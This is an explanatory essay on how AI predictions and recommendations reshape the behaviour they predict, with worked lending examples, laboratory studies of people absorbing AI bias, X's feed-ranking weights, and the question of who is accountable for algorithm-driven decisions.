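# How AI recommendations change the behaviour they predict, and who answers for the resulting decisions

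## What happens when a prediction changes the people it is about

A prediction about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Software now predicts what people will type, watch, buy and repay, and those people often see the prediction, or deal with someone who has used it, before they act.

*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) uses the predictive keyboard on a phone as an everyday example. The keyboard suggests a next word based on what its owner has typed before. The owner often accepts because one tap is quicker than typing the whole word. The software then learns from the finished message, including the accepted suggestions, and becomes a little more likely to offer the same words again. Someone who checked the phone's records a year later would see that the owner uses those words often, but could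 not tell how much of the habit came from the keyboard.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour becomes input to the system or its successor. A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the outcome it is about. It can do this without creating a feedback loop, if nobody collects the result and feeds it back. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

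Many systems go beyond making predictions and recommend an action. A system might predict that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date, but recommending detention also requires a judgement about how much a missed date matters. The recommendation may then go to a court, a benefits office or another body with institutional authority, which is the recognised right to make a binding decision. That authority should come with accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The software has neither authority nor accountability, although its output may have determined the decision.

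A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One estimates the chance that a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the estimate counts as correct. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate brings follow-up care, and when the patient stays well, the estimate counts as an error. The model that may have helped cause a death therefore appears more accurate. If the hospital then retrains the readmission model on data gathered since it came into use, the model would rate such patients as low-risk, and the hospital might then withdraw the care that had kept them from being readmitted.

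A prediction can go wrong, or come true, without anyone gaming it. People do game predictive models, for instance by tidying up their credit card use before a loan application, but nobody in these hospitals is trying to fool the software. Neither are drivers leaving a concert who all follow a navigation app down the same quick side road and jam it. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the traffic case to resist treating the whole subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

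### Four things that can change

"Changes behaviour" can refer to different effects, and the differences matter a great deal for the evidence. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

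The visitor's behaviour has certainly changed. The visitor's beliefs may have changed too, if the video made a claim about vaccines and persuaded the visitor. The visitor may also now want something different, having developed a taste for such videos after a month of watching them and started looking for them elsewhere. That would be a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants or values rather than in what the person does or believes.

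Then there are the site's own data, which can change while the visitor stays exactly the same. The site learns how people respond to the videos it displayed and learns next to nothing about the rest. Lenders have this problem in a pure form. Fybish and Susnjak, following a classification by Pagan and colleagues, point out that a lender who approves loans with a model ends up with repayment records for approved applicants only. The rejected applicants may have been perfectly good risks. Nobody has changed their conduct, and yet the next model will learn from a different population. (Police patrols, which find crime where commanders send them, create a similar gap.)

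The same click data can have different causes. If a visitor clicks more often on a certain kind of video, they may have acquired a new taste, or they may equally be clicking on whatever is at the top. To tell which, a researcher would have to observe the same person's choices with the ranking switched off, or find some other measure of what the person wants. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) define the loop between people and recommender systems as one in which users' choices train the system and the system shapes users' later preferences. But they also found that only a handful of studies had examined the full loop, and that the data in those studies typically covered what users chose but not what the platform had recommended beforehand. Given that evidence, it would have been safer to define the loop by its effect on users' later choices than on their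 preferences.

### An old doubt about forecasting

The worry that predictions change what they predict is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, so the forecast would no longer apply. He thought predictions about social life in general had the same problem. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the problem in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy".

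Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing separately about elections, replied in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect because nobody hears it, from a public one. Suppose a candidate would win 66% of the vote if no poll appeared, but every ten points of support in a published poll lower the candidate's share by one point because complacent supporters stay at home. A pollster who publishes 66% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 59.4%, but one who publishes 60% will be right, because the candidate will get exactly that.

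As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, Simon argued that at least one forecast will come true once published, provided the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The argument can be drawn on a square, with the published forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The outcomes form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge. This curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

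The proof answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but only in a limited way. It gives no method for finding the right number. It also requires the response to the forecast to be continuous, without jumps, and many institutions respond in jumps. For example, a school may offer extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. And a forecast that comes true need not be useful, or good for the people it covers.

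### The 2020 model

For decades, the standard theory in statistics and machine learning did not account for the effects of predictions on the people they describe. It assumes that data come from a fixed source, which a model can describe but not change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and keeps nearly all the rest of the theory.

In the standard theory, data come from a single distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from putting the model with those settings into use. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes putting a predictive model into use as a causal intervention on the people it covers. Its examples include the property company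 Zillow's house-price estimates, which affect what houses sell for.

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is once the outcome is known, and the sensible way to judge a model is by its average loss on the population it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call this the performative risk. It is awkward to work with because the model's parameters, θ, appear in it twice. Changing the model changes both its predictions and the people on whom the lender, hospital or platform will test those predictions.

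Retraining ignores the second appearance. The owner puts a model into use, collects the data that follow, and picks whichever new model has the lowest loss on those data:

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ(current))

Retraining has reached a stable point if it no longer changes the model, because the model already fits the behaviour it produces. A stable model is generally not the optimal one, which is the model with the lowest performative risk, meaning its error after people have reacted to it.

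Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people react mildly enough to changes in the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, the most that the distribution of data can move per unit of change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the model or the data. When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

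Retraining may never settle if people react strongly to the predictions. In one of the paper's toy cases, the outcome is certain to be 0 when the prediction is above one half and 1 when it is below. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining makes it predict 0. Every outcome is then 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The researchers also ran a simulation on real credit records, with applicants who adjusted some of their details to get better scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little and diverged when they could adjust a lot. This checks the algebra but isn't evidence about actual borrowers, since the researchers wrote the rule for how the simulated applicants reacted.

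The framework leaves out people's history. D(θ) depends only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice produces the same population twice. But an old default continues to affect a real borrower, and a person whose tastes have shifted may not shift back when the ranking changes. Later researchers have added memory to the framework, but the basic results do not include it.

### A lender that retrains

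The paper's leading example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, and thereby makes them riskier. Some invented numbers bring out how much follows from this. Suppose a lender faces a large group of similar borrowers and predicts that each will default with probability q. A worse score brings a dearer loan, a dearer loan is harder to repay, and so the true probability of default becomes

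p = 0.2 + 0.6q

The lender's first model predicts a default rate of 20%. When the lender prices loans on that prediction, 32% of borrowers default. The lender retrains and predicts 32%, and the rate rises to 39.2%. The convergence condition holds because the sensitivity ε is 0.6, which is less than γ/β (1 for squared error). Each round closes two fifths of the remaining gap, and the process settles when the predicted and actual default rates are both 50%.

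A borrower defaults with probability p, giving a squared error of (1 − q)², and repays with probability 1 − p, giving a squared error of q². The average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Substituting the formula for p gives 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q².

| Predicted probability of default (q) | Share of borrowers who then default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.232 |
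| 0.32 | 39.2% | 0.244 |
| 0.392 | 43.5% | 0.248 |
| 0.5 (stable point) | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.200 |

Repeated retraining has led the lender to the model with the highest error of all, which could happen without anyone being careless. Each update reduces the error on the last set of borrowers but increases it on the next. At the first retraining, the lender has data on borrowers of whom 32% defaulted. On those data, the new prediction of 0.32 has an error of 0.218, compared with 0.232 for the old one, so any competent analyst would switch. The new loan prices then produce a new set of borrowers, on whom the error is 0.244.

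The model at the stable point passes calibration, the usual test for predicted probabilities, because half the people to whom it assigns a 50% chance of default do default. But it is useless for telling who will repay. Its average squared error is 0.25, the same as answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question.

The lender can never learn from its own data that a better model exists. Suppose an analyst at the stable point proposes to predict 0 for everyone. Tested on the current borrowers, half of whom default, that prediction has an error of 0.5, twice that of the model in use. If the lender adopted it, loans would become cheap, defaults would fall to 20% and the error would be 0.2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing error. Learning means fitting the present population better, and steering means moving the population to where prediction is easier. In this example the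 proposal loses 0.25 on learning and gains 0.3 on steering. Retraining accounts only for learning, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an owner can verify a stable model from the data it produces, but to verify an optimal one the owner must know what would have happened under all the models that were never used.

The average error is the sum of p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the outcome is, and (p − q)², which measures how far the prediction q is from the true probability p. At the stable point, these parts are 0.25 and 0, for a total of 0.25. At q = 0, they are 0.16 and 0.04, for a total of 0.20. The lender's prediction is then wrong by 20 percentage points, but its average error is lower because borrowers have become easier to predict. A lender judged on average error can therefore benefit from making people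 more predictable.

But q = 1 is just as accurate. If the model predicts that every borrower is certain to default, the lender charges everyone the highest rate, and 80% default. The uncertainty is again 0.16 and the error again 0.2. An engineer told to minimise error would have no reason to prefer either model, even though a fifth of borrowers default under one and four fifths under the other.

The exact tie comes from the symmetry of the formula, but the pull towards predictability does not. Perdomo and colleagues work through a case with two groups, where each group's outcomes move partway towards the model's prediction for that group. With moderate values for the two quantities involved (0.2 for each), the groups' rates would be 70% and 30% if predictions had no influence. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and these become the actual rates. The model with the lowest error predicts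 about 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become about 77% and 23%. Exaggerating the difference between the groups lowers this model's error and widens the actual difference.

Another theorem in the same paper limits how far any stable model can be from any optimal one, under conditions much like those for convergence. The limit shrinks as the population becomes less sensitive to predictions, so retraining comes close to the best available model when predictions have only a faint influence. For the lender, the limit is at least 0.6, but no probability is more than 0.5 from the stable point, so the theorem doesn't rule out any probability for the lender's optimal model.

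*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) completes the work of 1954 by showing that a forecaster who may randomise a little can always find predictions that stay calibrated after people react to them. The forecaster can do so efficiently and without assuming that people react smoothly. However, such predictions can be worthless. Perdomo imagines an event whose true probability is always one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and very slightly more than 50% can pass calibration tests to any desired precision, but the squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. Publishing 0% would have given a true probability of 1% and an error of 0.01, and publishing 100% would have given the same error.

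This is one constructed case, and it is not evidence that any actual bank or school is in this position. It does show that calibration alone does not establish that an institution's scores are informative, or that the scores did not influence the outcomes they match.

One remedy is to use a loss function that rewards favourable outcomes as well as accuracy, an option Kim and Perdomo (2022) describe in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. If the lender also penalises each default, however accurate the forecast, 20% and 80% no longer tie. Fybish and Susnjak report Khosrowi's objection that a model designed to promote good outcomes may lose its credibility as a forecast. Khosrowi also objects to correcting for the model's influence, since that may throw away the good the influence could do. Either way, somebody has to decide what the model is for, on grounds other than statistics.

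### Who decides, and who answers

The mathematics describes a single decision maker who trains the model, sets the loan prices and wants the error to be low. Institutions divide these jobs. A software company may build the risk score, which is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something or have something happen to them. A manager decides what follows from a high score, an official signs the letter, and the law treats the decision as the agency's.

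The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Authority* (2004), draws a distinction that helps here. A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. A practical authority gives them a reason to act, as a legislature does with a speed limit. On a common view, the duty to keep to the limit comes from who set it, whatever drivers think of the number, and on Joseph Raz's influential account a directive goes further and displaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed. A risk score is at most a theoretical authority. It may be good evidence, and the official who receives it should weigh it with the rest. When officials stop weighing and simply comply, they treat a piece of evidence as an order, although nobody with the right to give orders has given one. (For credit scores, courts have had to rule on whether the score is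 then itself the decision.)

Automation bias makes officials less likely to override a system's recommendation. It is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows output that looks questionable, and errors of omission, where a person fails to notice or act on a system failure. Its example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which did not make predictions. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office relied on Horizon's miscalculations to wrongly prosecute more than 700 subpostmasters for theft and false accounting, despite contradictory evidence and internal warnings.

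The standard account of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself, but they must be possible. An ombudsman who can only expose and recommend may still count as a forum if a parliament will act on the findings. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because an agency can publish all its code without anyone being responsible for examining it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test to AI and argues that there is no accountability without sanction.

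Software can't currently take the actor's place in this relationship. Engineers can correct a model or switch it off, but it has no career or reputation to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, as DeBardeleben (2026) argues about AI agents in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. DeBardeleben also distinguishes accountability from liability. Liability gives an organisation a reason to prevent and repair harm, but a firm may pay compensation without anyone who took part in the decision ever having to explain it.

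At the stable point, half of the lender's borrowers are in default, and the staff who might answer for this each have a decent explanation. The analysts retrained the model on fresh data, as good practice requires. The loan officers followed a calibrated score, and the managers approved prices that matched the measured risk. These explanations leave out the fact that the loan prices helped to cause the defaults.

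Any system that scores, ranks or advises people therefore raises two questions. The first is what feeds back into the system. Pedreschi and colleagues list the records needed to answer this for each turn of the loop: what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the owner retrained the system on those reactions. The second is who answers for the result, which requires a person or body with a duty to explain the decision and a forum with the power to act on it.

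## Laboratory tests of people who learn from a biased AI

The lender in the previous section was invented, and its borrowers reacted to predictions according to a formula. Real people might ignore a system's output or correct for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to test what people do. Most of the tasks had a right answer, so the researchers could measure any drift away from it.

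### From people to a model and back

In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the participant then said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, so an unbiased participant would answer "more sad" 50% of the time. The group did so 53% of the time. Much of the excess came from the first quarter of the task, when the rate was 57%. It then fell to 52%, so people seem to have corrected themselves with practice.

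Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on all 5,000 answers, including the early ones, and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. When the researchers trained the model on the correct answers instead, it got 96% of new arrays right and had almost no bias, so it was capable of the task.

A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and afterwards with the model. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the second part, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer to the same array, and could then change their own. They did so in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed with them. Their initial answers also changed, from 50.7% "more sad" over the first 50 arrays with the model to 61.4% over the last 50. Participants could not have copied these answers, because they gave them before seeing the model's answer for that array,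 so the increase shows that they had begun to judge new faces as the model did.

The researchers also ran the chain with people in the model's place. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They called 54.8% of the arrays sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. When a third group saw the second group's answers, its rate of "more sad" hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

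### Why the model exaggerates

The first part of the amplification happens in training, because of noise in the labels. The participants' answers, which served as the labels, were correct only 63% of the time. If labels are that unreliable, the faces predict them only weakly, and a model fitted to be right as often as possible will favour the more common answer.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the labels are unrelated to the faces and 53% of them are "sad". A model that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match the labels in 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of cases. A model that always answered "sad" would match them in 53%. The second model is more accurate, but it increases the bias from 3 percentage points to 50. When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on random labels, it classified every array of faces as sad. When they switched just enough of the correct labels to create a 3-point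 bias, the model's bias was also 3 points. Training on the human answers, which fell between these two cases, produced a bias of 15 points.

Records of human judgement are usually noisy, so a bias too slight to notice in the records can be obvious in a model trained on them.

### How people weigh an AI's answer

The second part of the amplification depends on the people who see the model's output. They might have learned more from the model than from other people because its answers were more lopsided and more consistent, or because they expected an AI to be better at the task. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the model's answers came from a person, and told others that people's answers came from an AI.

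| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when contradicted | Own first answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7%, rising to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5%, rising to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0%, rising to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 51.5% on average, no trend |

Whether people gave way on the spot depended largely on the label. When they believed they were dealing with an AI, they gave way in about a third of disagreements, regardless of who or what had supplied the answers. The bias they learned over time depended on both the label and the content of the answers. As the third row shows, participants learned a bias from the slightly biased answers of ordinary people when those answers were labelled as an AI's, but no measurable bias when they were labelled correctly.

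Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured in more detail how people weigh an AI's advice against their own judgement. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. People who were already nearly certain barely changed their estimate when the AI agreed with them, but changed it a lot when the AI disagreed. Participants who had put the chance at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% after seeing "more likely over 21". Those who had started just below 50% moved by only about 8 points.

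According to probability theory, participants should have done nearly the reverse. The AI classified 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21 as "over 21", so that verdict should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.8. This would raise an estimate of 2.5% to roughly 7%, and one of 45% to 69%. The participants' revisions are partly defensible, because a person who feels sure and is contradicted learns something about their own reliability as well as about the photograph, and these participants were right only 62% of the time, against 76% for the AI. But Kovach and colleagues gave half of them the AI's accuracy rates, and this hardly changed how they revised their estimates.

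This pattern suggests how a biased system could shift the answers of people who never intended to defer to it. Their answers shift only when the system disagrees with them. An unbiased system disagrees in both directions, so the shifts tend to cancel out. A model that classifies 65% of arrays as sad will mostly disagree with people who answered "happy", so the shifts will mostly be toward "sad".

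### Accurate advice, biased advice and generated pictures

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate, and then saw that estimate. One algorithm was always correct, one was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

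With the accurate algorithm, the average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In longer runs with a single algorithm, the gain in accuracy reached 3.6 points and the bias in people's estimates averaged 5 points. Even then, people took on only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, a much weaker effect than with the faces. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both.

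Glickman and Sharot ran a test closer to daily life using Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44% of financial managers. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. At first they picked the white man 32% of the time. After viewing the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, they picked him 38% of the time. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

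This experiment tested only half of the loop, since nobody trained Stable Diffusion on the participants' choices. It is also harder to interpret than the experiments with faces or dots, because participants may have come to associate the job with white men, or may have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer the experimenters wanted.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes four groups of participants who all began by favouring stereotypical traits for men and women. A simulated AI then changed that tendency in different ways, depending on the bias the researchers had built into it, so exposure to a biased AI does not necessarily strengthen an existing prejudice.

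### Choices made under a prediction

Naito and Shirado (2026) tested predictions that, unlike those about faces or dots, could affect what they predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, they told people that an AI had predicted their next choice. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a philosophical thought experiment, and ran it with real money in two early studies. The whole project had 1,305 participants.

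Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only Box B. The participant is told that an AI has already predicted this choice, and that Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted "only Box B" and nothing if it predicted "both". The choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. No AI system actually made a prediction.

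In the first study, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar in Box A when facing an AI, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled Box B. In the larger second study, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random generator. People who leave Box A lose a quarter of the money if Box B is full ($3 instead of $4) and all of it if Box B is empty. About 43% of those facing an AI did this, which lowered the group's average earnings by 10.7% when Box B was full and 42.9% when it was empty.

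Naito and Shirado suggest that some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had foreseen. Someone who takes only Box B may reason that a good predictor would have expected this and filled the box. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning and disagree about whether it is rational. But this explanation fits the results only loosely. If the AI is right with probability a, whichever choice a person makes, then on this reasoning Box B alone is worth 3a dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − a). Box B alone is worth more only when a is above two thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, and those who took one box did not rate it reliably higher than those who took both. Some may have felt that the AI had predicted their choice without working out what that implied for their payoff.

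Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In imagined situations involving a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work, participants gave up the sure benefit in 11% of choices with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's.

In the final study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted "both" for half of them and "only Box B" for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both". Those people changed their choices because the prediction left Box B empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing that round. Even so, 31% of that group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the rate in the second study's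 random condition.

People may also change their behaviour because of their beliefs about how an AI assesses them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe it gives weight to analytical traits. If an employer trained its next model on applications assessed by AI, the training data would partly reflect applicants' guesses about the previous model.

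### Warnings and feedback

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people who worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether telling people that the system makes mistakes would help.

Participants played the part of clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, which had a 60/40 split between the two colours. In an experiment with 198 people, those who had read that AI can be biased and make mistakes got about 14% of these samples wrong once the AI was off, compared with about 28% for those who had read no warning. The wording of a warning may also matter. In an earlier experiment, people who read that 20% of the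 AI's recommendations were wrong followed its errors less than people who read nothing about its accuracy, while the equivalent statement that 80% were correct made no reliable difference. Even with the warning, people who had used the AI in the third experiment made more errors than people who had worked without an AI throughout.

People might learn better by experiencing the AI's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five with an AI assistant. The researchers chose which answer the assistant would argue for. For some participants, the assistant was right in each of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

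In their third experiment, which was the hardest test, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question. This was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
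| Participants never saw the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Four wrong answers in a row greatly harmed the assistant's credibility when people received feedback. Without feedback, the wrong answers did no detectable harm, since the difference in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance.

People could recognise some bad arguments. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants who disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But in the fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure about, the always-right assistant persuaded 90% of participants and the always-wrong one persuaded 89%. Participants could doubt an assistant's claim and still trust it the next time. Feedback did not fully prevent this. In the first experiment, participants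 saw the correct answers and rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still adopted its last answer.

Trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell when people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the assistant proved reliable. In their fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers.

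Outside the laboratory, as they point out, people may learn the correct answer late or never. If the prediction is performative, as the lender's was, even prompt feedback can mislead, because the outcome may match a prediction that helped to cause it.

### What the laboratory leaves out

All these participants made decisions about boxes, dots or strangers' faces. Glickman and Sharot's participants could earn a bonus of up to £2 in the face and dot tasks, while Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy. Nobody lost a home or a benefit because of a wrong answer, or had to justify one to a supervisor or a court. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might equally make it safer to agree with the machine, which is one way automation bias could serve an official's interests.

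The tasks were also short. The tissue experiments took about 15 minutes, so they show only that a bias lasts some minutes after the AI is removed. Glickman and Sharot do not determine how long the effect lasts.

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, a workplace study, compares the pass rates that professional auditors of mental health services gave before and after they began to receive an AI's recommendations. On checklist items where auditors agreed with the AI in less than 90% of cases, pass rates stayed much the same. On items with higher agreement, some pass rates rose sharply and others fell. Unlike the people judging faces, the auditors did not all drift in one direction. The AI may have caused these changes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

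The most serious gap is that nobody completed the loop by training a second model on the third group's answers, although Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect. The bias grew from 3 points in the first group to 11 points by the end of the third group's session. If a second model exaggerated that bias as much as the first model had, it would classify every array as sad, and people would presumably notice. It might exaggerate much less, since the amount depends on how noisy the new answers are.

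Experiments with more steps do not always show amplification. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

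## Social media feeds and political opinion

Social media companies train their rankings on users' reactions to posts that earlier rankings selected, which completes the feedback loop that Glickman and Sharot left open. But political opinions, unlike judgements about faces, usually have no right answer from which to measure drift, so to find out whether a feed changes opinions, researchers have to give different feeds to comparable people and ask them afterwards what they think.

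### How X ranks posts

X (2026) describes in its published documentation how it fills the "For You" feed, the one that users see by default. The software gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has reacted to before. A model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, following the author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

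score = weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) + …

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. After adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the highest-scoring posts go to the top.

Each like or reply is added to the user's history, which the model uses the next time it ranks posts. The model also learns from these histories in training, so one person's reactions affect what others see. If the user follows an author, that author's posts become candidates for the feed.

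The company chooses the weights, and they can matter more than the predictions. Twitter (now X) published a set in March 2023. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a repost, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking a politician's provocation and a 2% chance of replying to that. If only these two actions count, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.005, or 0.185, and the provocation scores 0.55. The provocation ranks higher even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

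X published newer weights in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, puts a like at 0.5 and a reply at 5, with a bonus of 15 added to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back. The provocation still outscores the photo without the bonus, by 0.11 to 0.075, but with it the photo scores 0.15 and ranks first.

That bonus was a response to a feedback loop. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. When people replied angrily, the system showed them more such posts. Bier wrote that favouring friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. That estimate is Bier's own, but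 a head of product was in a position to know that the loop existed.

### Clicks as evidence of what people want

An angry reply shows that a post held someone's attention, but not that the person wants more posts like it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 715 American users of X a standard questionnaire about their values, collected their feeds, and labelled the values that each post expressed. Posts from accounts people chose to follow tended to match their stated values. But among the posts available, the algorithm was more likely to amplify those that clashed with users' stated values.

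The mismatch was clearest for replies. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but that the algorithm seemed to learn disproportionately from them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein could not say whether they argued more or saw more posts they disliked. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that replying caused the mismatch, though Bier's account is consistent with that explanation.

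*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users, when asked about individual tweets, only slightly preferred those in their engagement-ranked feed to those in a chronological one. They were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a manager who looked only at time spent would conclude that users were getting what they wanted.

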